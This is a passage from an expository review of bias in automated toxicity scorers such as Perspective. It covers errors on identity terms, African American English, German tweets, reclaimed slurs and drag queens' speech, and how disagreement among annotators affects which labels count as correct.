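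Even small increases in toxicity scores can reverse a comparison. Raters judged 219 passages of about 200 words for incivility on a ten-point scale. *PBS NewsHour* averaged 3.9 and MSNBC's *The Rachel Maddow Show* averaged 5.0, but Perspective gave PBS the slightly higher mean toxicity score, 0.17 compared with 0.15 for MSNBC. PBS had 196 segments containing a word that had failed the template test, often a term for identity, violence or sex, compared with 55 on MSNBC. Identity terms were only part of the cause. PBS also had more segments with offensive words, often in reports of what other people had said, and Perspective did not detect the sarcasm in MSNBC's uncivil passages.

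### Flagging the name and missing the hatred

A scorer that relies on identity terms and slurs can also miss hatred expressed without them. One hateful sentence from ToxiGen, a collection of partly machine-written statements about minority groups, links people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin without using a slur or naming a race.

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error in five commercial moderation services: Perspective and services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They sent more than five million queries to these services between March and August 2024. The English test sets contained roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. Here are the results for Perspective and for Amazon Comprehend, one of the two services the team rated best overall.

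| Test set | Perspective, false positive rate | Perspective, miss rate | Amazon, false positive rate | Amazon, miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (forum comments) | 3.3% | 20.9% | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| HateXplain (short posts, explicit hatred) | 42.3% | 20.6% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus (posts with veiled hatred) | 21.8% | 55.0% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| ToxiGen (veiled hatred, partly machine-written) | 1.2% | 75.4% | 7.2% | 51.9% |

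On ToxiGen, Perspective had the lowest false positive rate of the five services and the highest miss rate. It flagged few ToxiGen statements of any kind, so its low false positive rate is weak evidence that Jigsaw had solved the problem with identity terms. Its AUC was 0.83, so hateful statements usually scored higher than harmless ones, but most hateful statements still scored below the threshold.

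Some of the errors behind the 42.3% on HateXplain may also come from the difference between toxicity and hate speech. Hartmann and colleagues estimated how much each word contributed to the wrongly flagged posts by masking words and scoring the posts again. For Perspective, the top five words included "gay", a swear word, "loser" and "coward". An insult like "loser" can be toxic by Jigsaw's definition without being hate speech.

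Perspective did best on Civil Comments, a dataset that Jigsaw had published. Its AUC there was 0.97, within the 0.97 to 0.99 range that Jigsaw reports from its own tests, but it was between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other three datasets, so Jigsaw's figures were a poor guide to its performance on other kinds of text.

Some of the results support Jigsaw's defence. Two of the researchers read a sample of each service's errors and sorted them by type. Neutral sentences that contained an identity term made up 6% of Perspective's false positives, compared with 15% to 27% for the other services. Hartmann and colleagues also note that HateCheck, a suite of short test cases, had revealed no systematic bias in Perspective against particular groups, although it did not cover veiled hatred. These results suggest that Jigsaw's work reduced the simplest form of the error. However, the sorting involved a lot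 of judgement, and the researchers considered 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives hateful.

Seven years after Google's Jigsaw unit described this problem and a remedy, Google's Natural Language service still flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, though half of the 400 were harmless.

Hartmann and colleagues also swapped identity terms in about 35,000 sentences, replacing the name of a marginalised group with that of a dominant one. All five services gave higher scores to sentences with LGBTQIA+ terms, and the word "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average. The services therefore flagged too many harmless mentions of LGBTQIA+ people, yet veiled hatred against the same group was among the hatred they missed most.

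For some groups, the bias was in the opposite direction. In most of the tests, Latinx terms lowered the score compared with "white", and hatred against Latinx and Asian people often went undetected. Hartmann and colleagues think the training data contained too few attacks on these groups, the reverse of the imbalance for "gay".

Sabadin and colleagues argue that scorers both flag harmless text and miss hateful text because their scores depend on a text's wording and not on what the writer is doing with it. Moving the threshold cannot fix both errors, since reducing one increases the other.

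Tests based on identity terms also leave out abuse that never mentions the target's group. Nakka (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Google Perspective API by Race and Gender*, compared Perspective's performance by the recipient's race and gender, using a million tweets sent to US state legislators in January 2021. Perspective predicted toxicity towards men better than toxicity towards women, and its performance also varied by race, without a simple pattern. A hostile tweet to a female legislator need not contain the word "woman", so adding harmless sentences with that word to the training data might not close the gap. For anyone comparing how much abuse male and female politicians receive, the direction of the errors matters as much as their number, because extra false positives on tweets to women would exaggerate the abuse they receive and extra misses would understate it.

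## Dialects and languages that score as more toxic

Harmless text can score too high even if it names no social group. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report that Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 0.06 and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 0.95. In African American English (AAE), "his ass" can simply mean "him", and speakers of the dialect do not take the second sentence as hostile.

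To measure how often this happens, researchers need large numbers of tweets in AAE rather than a few striking sentences. Twitter does not record users' dialects, so researchers have to infer them.

### Inferring dialect from location and vocabulary

Most studies of toxicity and AAE rely on one collection of tweets, which Blodgett, Green and O'Connor introduced in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). It holds 59.2 million location-tagged tweets, mostly sent from phones, by 2.8 million people in the United States. The researchers looked up the racial make-up of each person's census block group, a small neighbourhood unit. They then used a statistical model to learn four vocabularies, one each for non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic black, Hispanic and Asian residents. The model assumes that people draw on these vocabularies roughly in proportion to the make-up of their neighbourhood,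 but it allows each tweet its own mix and estimates what share of the tweet's words came from each vocabulary. Researchers commonly count a tweet as AAE if the share from the black vocabulary is above 80%, and as White-aligned English (WAE) if the share from the white vocabulary is above 80%.

*Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017), a follow-up by Blodgett and O'Connor, explains that a tweet can get a high AAE share because its author lives in a mostly black neighbourhood or because it contains many words that rarely appear in the other vocabularies. Either can apply to an author who isn't black, and many African Americans write standard English some or all of the time. Because the model counts single words, it can also miss grammatical features of AAE, such as the missing "are" in "They walking too fast".

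The method does detect real features of AAE, since tweets with a high AAE share contain spellings and grammar that linguists had already described in the dialect. But it is a rough guide to race. Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between a tweet's AAE share and whether its author identified as African American in a survey.

*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* raises the possibility that the model uses swear words as evidence of dialect, which would be a more serious problem for research on toxicity. If a swear word is more common in black neighbourhoods, tweets containing it get a higher AAE share, so a sample of high-scoring tweets will contain more swearing than African Americans' tweets generally do.

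### From labels to classifiers

Sap and colleagues first examined the labels that crowd workers had given to two collections of tweets, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000. A tweet's AAE share had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.355 with the label "abusive" in the larger one. The correlations with the more serious labels were much weaker, at −0.06 for "hate speech" and 0.14 for "hateful".

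They then trained a neural network on each collection and tested it on tweets held back from training.

| Training data | Result | AAE | WAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection | Wrongly labelled offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Smaller collection | Wrongly labelled harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Smaller collection | Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Larger collection | Wrongly labelled abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
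| Larger collection | Wrongly labelled harmless | 4.2% | 30.5% |
| Larger collection | Accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

Both classifiers were too harsh on AAE and too lenient on WAE. The first was still more accurate on AAE, probably because most AAE tweets in that collection were labeled "offensive", so a classifier that called nearly all of them offensive would usually match the label. The 46.3% figure is also based on few tweets, since the sizes Sap and colleagues give imply that the test set had only about 840 tweets not labeled "offensive" across all dialects.

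How researchers collected the tweets probably contributed. For the smaller collection, they searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate speech vocabulary. Some of those terms are common in AAE, so the search returned many AAE tweets, few of which lacked such terms. This resembles the imbalance that Dixon and colleagues found for the word "gay", except that here the labels may also be wrong.

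The classifiers showed the same tendency on other tweets. The one trained on the smaller collection gave AAE tweets an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for WAE tweets. Sap and colleagues repeated the test on 5.4 million tweets by survey participants who had stated their race, so they did not have to infer dialect. The averages were 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors. This is better evidence that the effect reaches African Americans and not just tweets with a certain vocabulary, but the gap is much smaller.

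The same paper's evidence on Perspective is weaker. In December 2018, Perspective's toxicity scores had correlations with AAE of 0.31 and 0.45 on the two labelled collections, but only 0.06 on random tweets from the Blodgett collection. In the survey data, their correlation with African American authorship was 0.04. Only 374 of the 4,132 survey participants were African American, which would keep that correlation low even if the average scores differed noticeably. All four correlations are positive, but they do not measure how often Perspective makes errors.

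In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber ran a similar test on five datasets, including the two that Sap and colleagues used. They trained a simple classifier on each, based on words and short phrases, and compared its output on 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly wrote AAE and 14.5 million by people who mostly wrote WAE. The largest gap was for "offensive", a label given to 17.3% of AAE tweets and 6.5% of WAE tweets. The smallest clear gap was for "harassment", at 3.2% and 2.3%. Feminist and anti-racist activists had labelled one of the datasets, but the classifier trained on it still labelled AAE tweets sexist about twice as often as WAE tweets. WAE tweets had the higher rate in only one category, racism in a dataset whose racist examples were mostly anti-Muslim, and both rates were below half a percent.

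### Telling annotators the likely dialect

Sap and colleagues tested whether annotators judge AAE more harshly because they don't recognise it. They used Amazon Mechanical Turk to collect five judgements on each of 1,351 tweets. One group of workers saw only the text, as Perspective's annotators had. A second group also saw the tweet's inferred dialect, and a third saw the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

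| What workers saw | Could offend somebody | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Text and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Text and likely race of author | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information made workers significantly less likely to think that a tweet could offend somebody. Only the author's likely race made a significant difference to whether the tweet offended them personally.

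However, the second and third groups were also told that the n-word and the suffix "-ass" are considered harmless in AAE or when black people use them, and some workers may simply have followed these instructions. About three quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues add that a wish not to seem prejudiced could have influenced their answers. The labels therefore depend partly on what researchers tell annotators about the writer, and the experiment cannot establish which set of labels is right.

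### The argument for dialect bias and the profanity objection

The usual argument for dialect bias goes like this:

1. Classifiers flag AAE tweets more often than WAE tweets.
2. AAE tweets are not, on average, more toxic.
3. Therefore the difference comes from errors.
4. The dialect causes those errors.

The evidence for higher flag rates is strong, since they appear across several datasets and kinds of classifier. The claim that AAE tweets are no more toxic than WAE tweets is an assumption, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. They add that checking it would require a deep understanding of the norms around profane and toxic speech. Davidson and colleagues expected racist language to be more common in WAE tweets, if anything, because white people often direct it at African Americans. Neither team had people judge a random sample of tweets in both dialects.

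If the assumption holds, the difference must come from errors, but they need not all be false positives on AAE. Some could be toxic WAE text that the classifier missed, and the classifiers that Sap and colleagues trained made many errors of this kind. Lowering the scores of AAE text would correct the false positives but not the misses.

The AAE samples contain more profanity, so perhaps the classifiers respond to swear words and would give a WAE tweet with the same words an equally high score. Davidson and colleagues found the n-word ending in "-a" in about 2.25% of AAE tweets and 0.15% of WAE tweets, and the word "bitch" in 1.7% of AAE tweets and 0.5% of WAE tweets.

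In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran toxic-bert, the original Detoxify model, on 10,000 tweets in African American English (AAE) and 10,000 in standard American English, all from the Blodgett collection. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for standard American English, a ratio of about 1.9 (Ghimire reports 1.8). The average "identity hate" score was almost nine times as high for AAE. But Ghimire did not match the tweets for content and assumed that all 20,000 were harmless, so the paper's "false positive rates" are the shares of all tweets that were flagged, whether or not they were toxic. The median AAE score was only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets must have pulled up the average. Even a scorer that ignored dialect, giving 0.9 to any tweet with a swear word and 0.05 to any other, would produce the same two averages if 27% of the AAE tweets and 12% of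 the others contained swear words.

Sap and colleagues made a first attempt to rule out such an explanation. For each word in the vocabulary, they removed all tweets containing it and recalculated the correlation between AAE and the labels. Almost all correlations persisted. The exception was the "hateful" label, where removing tweets with the n-word reduced the correlation from 0.14 to 0.05. This rules out most single words as the explanation, but not profanity as a whole, because removing one swear word leaves the others in place.

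Davidson and colleagues instead compared only tweets that contained the same word. Among tweets with the n-word, the classifier trained on the smaller of Sap's two collections called 57.8% of AAE tweets and 64.5% of WAE tweets hate speech. It called another 41.8% of the AAE tweets and 34.7% of the WAE tweets offensive. They treat the higher rate of "offensive" labels for AAE tweets as a remaining disparity. But the classifier gave one label or the other to 99.6% of the AAE tweets and 99.2% of the WAE tweets, and the combined rates are also nearly equal with the larger collection. This favours the profanity objection for toxicity scorers, which give a single score for rudeness and hatred alike.

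This isn't conclusive, though, because when a word gets nearly every tweet flagged, the rest of the tweet can make little difference. The harassment classifier flagged few tweets with the n-word, so a difference between dialects could still appear. It flagged 8.5% of those in AAE and 7.8% of those in WAE, a ratio of 1.1, down from 1.4 for all tweets.

Topic could also explain part of the gap. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, sorted the tweets in one of these datasets by topic and found that some topics strongly associated with AAE also had an unusually high share of tweets labeled abusive.

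### Separating swear words from grammar

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, trained two classifiers on the same collections as Sap and colleagues. They used BERT, a more capable language model than the earlier studies had used. They then took roughly 6,000 AAE tweets with swear words and replaced only those words with milder ones of similar meaning.

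| Category | Original tweets | Swear words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive (smaller collection) | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Hate speech (smaller collection) | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Abusive (larger collection) | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Hateful (larger collection) | 27.9% | 5.5% |

With the categories combined, the share of tweets that the second classifier flagged fell from 96% to 57%. Swear words therefore account for much of the flagging in these tweets. The tweets that were still flagged are hard to interpret because the replacement did not always work. In a sample of 50 tweets the team checked by hand, 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated this part of the study and broadly confirmed it, but the size of the effect depended on how they chose the replacement words.

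Harris and colleagues also looked for four kinds of AAE grammar, such as "be" for a habitual action ("he be working out") and double negatives. These seemed to make little difference to the first classifier, which labeled 28.5% of the full set of 50,000 AAE tweets as offensive and between 25% and 29% of the tweets with each kind of grammar.

This test was rather weak, however. The Blodgett model had already classified all 50,000 tweets as AAE, so the test only compared AAE tweets with each other. The team identified grammar by searching for listed words and phrases, including "gonna" and "wanna", which Americans of all backgrounds use. Harris and colleagues call for a comparison with equivalent sentences in standard English.

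Profanity and grammar are also hard to separate in AAE. Linguists call the use of "his ass" for "him" the ass camouflage construction, in which the swear word works much like part of a pronoun. A researcher who changes it to "his butt" removes a swear word but also changes the grammar. As with friendly insults, a high score for a harmless sentence of this kind is an error whether the scorer reacts to the swear word or to the dialect. But if swear words explain most of the gap, it should be much smaller for AAE speakers who don't swear.

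### The same meaning in another dialect

The most direct test for dialect bias is to score the same message in two dialects. Rios points out in *FuzzE* that such pairs are hard to collect because people do not normally write the same message in both.

In a pair of examples without profanity from Resende, "I can't forget you" scored 0.04 on Perspective, and "Cant fuhgit you" scored 0.24. On the original Detoxify model, the scores were 0.03 and 0.76, and on the "unbiased" version they were 0.02 and 0.53. The spelling alone put harmless text above a threshold of 0.5 on both Detoxify models.

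Removing every sentence that contained any of 363 swear words did not significantly change the study's larger results, which also suggests that profanity is not the only cause. In the analysis of tweets, sentences with more AAE expressions scored higher on Perspective and the original Detoxify model after statistical controls, although the coefficient for swear words was about four times as large on Perspective. But the list of AAE expressions, which came from a dictionary of black slang, is a doubtful measure of dialect. Interviews with white speakers from Ohio contained an average of 480 of the listed expressions, compared with 434 in interviews with African Americans.

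In August 2026, Kim, Choi and Kim published a more controlled comparison, *Not Safe for All*. They took 4,616 image-generator prompts in standard American English, 2,400 harmless and 2,216 toxic, and had the language model GPT-5.4 rewrite each one in five dialects. They then tested three prompt filters: NSFW-T, a small open-source classifier; LatentGuard, which compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's moderation service.

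| Dialect | NSFW-T, false positive rate | LatentGuard, detection rate | OpenAI, detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 15.6% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
| AAE | 32.4% | 52.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 45.2% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean English | 21.3% | 41.9% | 28.5% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 34.6% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 41.7% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts in AAE about twice as often as the same prompts in standard English, but those in Jamaican English only half as often. OpenAI's service almost never flagged a harmless prompt in any dialect, but it missed more of the toxic ones in AAE and Jamaican English. Whether non-standard English scores as more toxic therefore depends on the filter and the dialect. Kim and colleagues describe LatentGuard as over-flagging toxic prompts. Flagging more of them is not in itself a mistake, but the unequal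 treatment is a problem, as is a rise in false positives on AAE from 3.8% to 8.1%.

To test whether the filters wrongly flag any unfamiliar text, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, as measured by a separate language-and-image model. The typos changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a percentage point. A prompt for a picture of a boy on a skateboard scored 0.05 in standard English, 0.04 with typos and 0.92 in AAE.

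The obvious weakness is that GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect prompts. Kim and colleagues used a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to translate them back into standard English, and compared the results with the originals. OpenAI's service classified both versions the same way in 98.9% of the pairs, and an automatic judge found the same content in 98.5%. This makes it unlikely that GPT-5.4 changed what the prompts depicted. But translating back can also remove whatever the first translation added. In one published example, GPT-5.4 turned "exhausted" into "tired as hell" for the AAE version, adding mild profanity that a matched comparison is supposed to exclude. No native speakers checked the prompts, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the measured difference may come from how GPT-5.4 writes AAE rather than from the dialect itself.

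These filters also do a different job from Perspective and Detoxify, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over. But the study does show that changing the dialect while keeping the depicted scene the same can change a filter's result. Filters also miss toxic prompts in languages other than English. OpenAI's service detected 31.9% of toxic prompts in standard German and 24.1% in Bavarian.

### German and English

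Perspective's errors also differ between languages. Nogara and colleagues scored 2.7 million random tweets from European countries in 2022. The median toxicity score was 0.075 in Germany, Austria and Switzerland and 0.023 in the other countries. To check whether German speakers were ruder, the team machine-translated tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored them again. The median for the German tweets fell from 0.132 to 0.012.

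The gap between German and English is unlikely to come entirely from translation software, which might lower the English scores by toning down swearing. Italian tweets scored almost the same in Italian and in English translation, and when the team translated Italian tweets into both German and English, the German versions again scored higher. Summaries of Wikipedia articles, which contain little abuse in any language, also scored higher in German than in English.

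The effect on moderation depends on the threshold. Nogara and colleagues report that, in a sample of 10,000 German tweets about vaccines, a threshold of 0.7 would remove ten times more tweets in German than in English translation. Across all thresholds the median increase was 430%, which they summarise in the published abstract (2025) as four times more. Lee, in the University of Southern California article *Uncovering a German Toxic Language Bias in Google's AI Tool*, gives the fourfold figure for the default threshold and reports that German versions scored 8.5% higher. The difference is actually 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is large when most tweets score below 0.2.

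Nogara and colleagues also report a positive correlation of 0.9 between the gap and the German score, and conclude that Perspective overrates the most toxic German tweets most. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the gap is the German score minus the English one. Most English scores were close to zero, so the gap would rise with the German score almost automatically.

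The cause of the German scores is unknown. The letters ä, ö and ü do not explain it, because German tweets without them had the same pattern of scores. The team also could not find particular words that were responsible. A handful of scores, identical to eight decimal places, made up more than 10% of the German results, which did not happen in other languages. This looks more like a technical fault in the model than a result of annotators' beliefs about German speakers.

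For research that compares countries, the size of the error matters more than its cause. Nogara and colleagues cite a study of the QAnon conspiracy theory on Telegram, in which researchers used Perspective and found German messages more toxic than English ones. Perspective could have produced that result even if the German messages were no ruder.

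## Reclaimed words, in-group speech and disagreement among annotators

To calculate a false positive rate, researchers must first decide which texts are harmless. This is easy for "I am a gay man" but harder for an insult between friends or a reclaimed slur, which members of the targeted group now use without hostility. Readers who disagree about such texts may know different things about the speaker or hold different views on race, swearing and free speech. If a text has no single correct label, a flag can be correct by one reader's standard and a false positive by another's.

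### Drag queens and white nationalists

Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, used Perspective to compare tweets by prominent American drag queens with tweets by white nationalists. The drag queens had all appeared on the television contest *RuPaul's Drag Race*, and the white nationalists came from a HuffPost list of 62 Twitter users who described themselves that way (Sulmicelli, 2023, *Algorithmic content moderation and the LGBTQ+ community’s freedom of expression*). The team analysed 114,000 tweets. Toxicity levels ranged from about 0.17 to 0.38 for the drag queens' accounts and from about 0.21 to 0.29 for the white nationalists'. Some drag queens therefore scored higher than every white nationalist, though the lowest scores also belonged to drag queens.

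Dias Oliva and colleagues attribute the high scores to mock impoliteness, remarks that would be insulting from an outsider but that members of a group recognise as friendly. Drag queens call one form of it "reading". *Haute couture?* (2023), an article about the reading contests on *RuPaul's Drag Race*, takes its title from an example: "Haute couture? More like haute glue!" McKinnon's *The use of ‘reading’ as an interactional practice of mock impoliteness* analysed the backstage talk of four drag performers, who valued such insults as a way of "building a thick skin" against a hostile world. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one likely to make someone leave a conversation, but an insult of this kind keeps people in it. However, four performers are a small sample, and a tweet can reach readers who don't realise the insult is friendly.

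Nobody labelled the tweets as toxic or harmless, so the comparison cannot show whether Perspective scored the drag queens too high or the white nationalists too low. Both probably contributed. On its own, the word "gay" scored 0.76, "lesbian" 0.61, "sissy" 0.83 and "bitch" 0.98, so some of the drag queens' ordinary vocabulary would raise their scores even when they weren't joking. White supremacists, by contrast, use little profanity online, according to the Anti-Defamation League's report *Language of White Supremacy*, which advises platforms to give swearing less weight. Some of the drag queens' tweets may also have been genuinely rude. But when Dias Oliva and colleagues read individual tweets, they found some in which a conventionally offensive word had a different meaning in LGBTQ speech that Perspective had missed.

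Newer systems make similar errors. USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) describes research by Dorn and Kezar, two doctoral students at the university, who found that large language models routinely mislabel queer people's speech as harmful, especially when it contains reclaimed slurs.

### The same word in two uses

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) avoids the problem of missing labels by using short texts written so that nearly everyone would label them the same way. It borrows functional tests from software engineering, where each test checks one ability of a program with cases written for that purpose. Its 29 tests contain 3,728 texts. Eighteen tests cover different expressions of hatred, and the other eleven cover harmless texts that resemble them. To choose the tests, the team reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people who worked for organisations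 dealing with online hate, most of whom had been targets of it themselves.

Several tests keep a word the same but change how it is used. Sabadin and colleagues illustrate this by pairing some of the texts. "That's only natural for a queer like you" is hateful, but "We fought hard for queer rights" is not. "What is it with you fucking women?" is hateful, but "That's a great fucking idea" is not.

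Röttger and colleagues tested four classifiers: Perspective, the commercial moderation service SiftNinja, and two BERT models, each trained on one of the two tweet collections that Sap and colleagues had used to study dialect in 2019. The classifiers correctly labeled between 18.5% and 39.5% of the 81 texts with reclaimed slurs, but between 98% and 100% of the 100 texts with harmless profanity. The table shows the share of texts that each classifier flagged as hateful.

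| Classifier | Hateful, with slur | Harmless, with reclaimed slur | Hateful, with profanity | Harmless, with profanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller collection | 60.4% | 60.5% | 82.9% | 1.0% |
| BERT, larger collection | 41.0% | 66.7% | 72.9% | 0.0% |
| Perspective | 66.0% | 71.6% | 100.0% | 2.0% |
| SiftNinja | 50.0% | 81.5% | 1.4% | 0.0% |

Both BERT models and Perspective mostly distinguished hateful from harmless profanity. SiftNinja never flagged harmless profanity, but this means little because it rarely flagged hateful profanity either. All four classifiers flagged harmless texts containing slurs at least as often as hateful ones, which suggests that they responded mostly to the word itself and not to how it was used. This doesn't prove that a reclaimed slur scores higher than the same slur in an attack, because the two slur tests probably don't contain the same slurs in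 the same proportions.

The results also varied widely by slur. Perspective flagged all 51 texts that contained the n-word or one of two anti-gay slurs, but only 4 of the 15 that contained "bitch". The BERT model trained on the smaller collection correctly classified 17 of the 19 texts with the n-word, but the one trained on the larger collection got all 19 wrong. Since the two models have the same design, the difference must come from their training data. The overall figures of 18.5% to 39.5% therefore depend partly on which slurs the team included.

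Sabadin and colleagues think that classifiers' training data contains plenty of harmless profanity but few slurs used in solidarity. They conclude that classifiers misjudge in-group uses of slurs, not profanity in general. That is a reasonable reading for hate speech, which HateCheck tests, but it doesn't apply to toxicity scores. Röttger and colleagues used Perspective's "identity attack" score with a threshold of 0.5, whereas Perspective's toxicity score overrates harmless profanity.

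HateCheck also leaves out texts on which people disagree. Five trained annotators judged each text, and if fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the team removed that text and all others from the same template. The team wrote no tests for jokes, because its interviews and earlier research showed no consensus on when a joke is hateful. Agreement among the annotators was 0.93, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Welbl and colleagues used a similar statistic and measured agreement of 0.49 on text written by language models. HateCheck is good evidence that classifiers fail on reclaimed slurs even when the right answer is clear, but it gives no guidance on texts whose right answer is disputed.

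### Who finds what offensive

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied how annotators' identities and beliefs affect their ratings. In their first study, 641 American crowd workers rated the same 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts expressed prejudice against black people, five were in AAE, and five contained swear words. The workers then answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including a standard set that measures racist beliefs.

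The clearest result was that workers who scored higher on racist beliefs rated the anti-black posts as less racist (correlation −0.57) and less offensive (−0.51). Conservatives also gave these posts lower ratings. The workers' own race mattered less. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, black workers gave the posts an average of 3.85 and white workers 3.59.

The evidence that annotators' attitudes affect their ratings of AAE is much weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports that conservatives and people with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic. But in the first study, racist beliefs had a correlation of only 0.09 with how racist the workers found the AAE posts. Those beliefs accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings, compared with about a third for the anti-black posts. No attitude predicted how offensive workers found the AAE posts.

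The second study was closer to ordinary annotation. In it, 173 workers rated 571 posts, with six workers per post, and the AAE posts could contain swear words and slurs. Conservatives and people with traditional values rated these AAE posts as more offensive, while the link with racist beliefs fell just short of statistical significance. Conservatives also rated AAE posts containing the n-word as considerably more racist. One possible explanation, according to Sap and colleagues, is that some people consider any mention of race to be racist.

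The researchers had expected white annotators to find African American English (AAE) more offensive than black annotators did, but they found no such difference. Only about 83 of the 641 workers in the first study were black, so it could have missed a modest difference. Its five AAE posts also contained no slurs, the words for which a reader's background might matter most.

Sap and colleagues then compared Perspective's scores with the ratings in the second study. On anti-black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with racism ratings by workers who held more racist beliefs and at 0.17 with ratings by the others. They conclude that Perspective seems to underestimate anti-black content much as the first group does. The evidence is suggestive at best, since the difference was not quite statistically significant, both correlations are low, and the team describes the comparison as a pilot.

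*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* is the largest of these studies, with 17,280 participants. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to flag a random comment from Reddit, Twitter or the forum 4chan as toxic. This is compatible with the study of drag queens, in which the supposed error was too much flagging, because few random comments are friendly teasing between gay people, and someone can be lenient about teasing but strict about attacks. Attacks on somebody's identity made up 39% of the comments that participants found toxic but Perspective scored low.

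### Whose judgement should count

Most datasets settle disagreement among annotators by majority vote or averaging. The best argument for this comes from Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, which depends on how readers are likely to react. If the annotators are a fair sample of the readers, the majority's reaction directly measures toxicity as Jigsaw defines it. Voting also limits the effect of one careless annotator.

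But a majority can outvote the only people who understand a text. Suppose that 13% of annotators, the share of black workers in the first of the two studies by Sap and colleagues, recognise a post as friendly, and that everyone else finds it toxic. If five randomly chosen annotators judge it, the probability that at least three of them recognise it as friendly is

Σ C(5, *k*) × 0.13ᵏ × 0.87⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.018,

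where the sum runs over *k* = 3, 4 and 5. The post would get a toxic label about 98% of the time. Hiring more annotators from the same pool would only make that label more certain.

One alternative is to let the group concerned decide what counts as toxic. On this view, its members have knowledge that outsiders lack, such as how to tell whether a drag queen's "read" is hostile. Hartmann and colleagues want affected communities to help define toxicity for whatever replaces Perspective.

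It is often unclear which group's members should label a post. If a gay man jokingly calls a woman a "bitch", gay men know the style of humour, but the word has been used to demean women. Members of a group also disagree with one another. Sap and colleagues found that annotators' politics predicted their ratings of African American English (AAE) posts better than their race did, so replacing white annotators with black ones might change the labels less than expected. The relevant knowledge may be familiarity with the dialect, which an annotator's race does not guarantee.

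Researchers can also keep the disagreement among annotators and report how their judgements were spread. Hartmann and colleagues argue that a toxicity score should reflect how far people agree, so that readers can see which texts are contested. This is technically easy. Welbl and colleagues, for example, trained one of their classifiers on the share of annotators who found each comment toxic instead of on a yes-or-no label.

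Even if a text is scored by the share of annotators who find it toxic, somebody still has to choose a cutoff, because a moderator must either delete a comment or keep it. The share can also hide differences between groups of annotators. A share of 40% could mean that 40% of each group found the text toxic, or that everyone in one group did and nobody in the other. The share is also imprecise when there are few annotators. If the true figure is 40%, the standard error with five annotators is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 5), or about 22 percentage points.

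Recording individual judgements together with the annotators' groups still seems the best of these options for comparing language models. Researchers can then calculate a majority vote or the verdict of any recorded group, and check whether the ranking of the models depends on that choice. They cannot recover individual judgements from a majority label. Recording judgements by group requires more annotators per text, and somebody still has to decide which groups to record.

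Annotators may also need to know who is speaking. Hartmann and colleagues propose that Perspective's successor take the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation into account, and report when this information is missing. They acknowledge that this would mean holding more personal data about the people it would put most at risk. When a language model wrote the text, it isn't obvious who should count as the speaker.

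### Text without a speaker

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind did not tell annotators about dialect or race when asking them to judge text written by language models, although Sap and colleagues' 2019 experiment had found that such information makes people less likely to judge AAE tweets offensive. They admitted that some of their annotators might not know that African Americans reclaim offensive terms and use them safely. But they argued that language models "do not have an identity", so it is not safe for generated text to include reclaimed terms, even if members of the group can use them. They added that this would be the wrong approach for some applications, but did not name any.

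The argument has some force for reclaimed slurs, which are friendly because the listener recognises the speaker as a member of the group, and a chatbot cannot be one. But AAE has many other features that annotators misjudge. "I saw his ass yesterday" contains no slur, and an annotator who doesn't know the construction may mark it as toxic whoever wrote it. A chatbot's lack of identity is therefore a poor reason to withhold information about dialect from annotators. The argument also fits the DeepMind experiments imperfectly, because the models there were continuing passages from web pages, which may already have a narrator or speaker with an identity.

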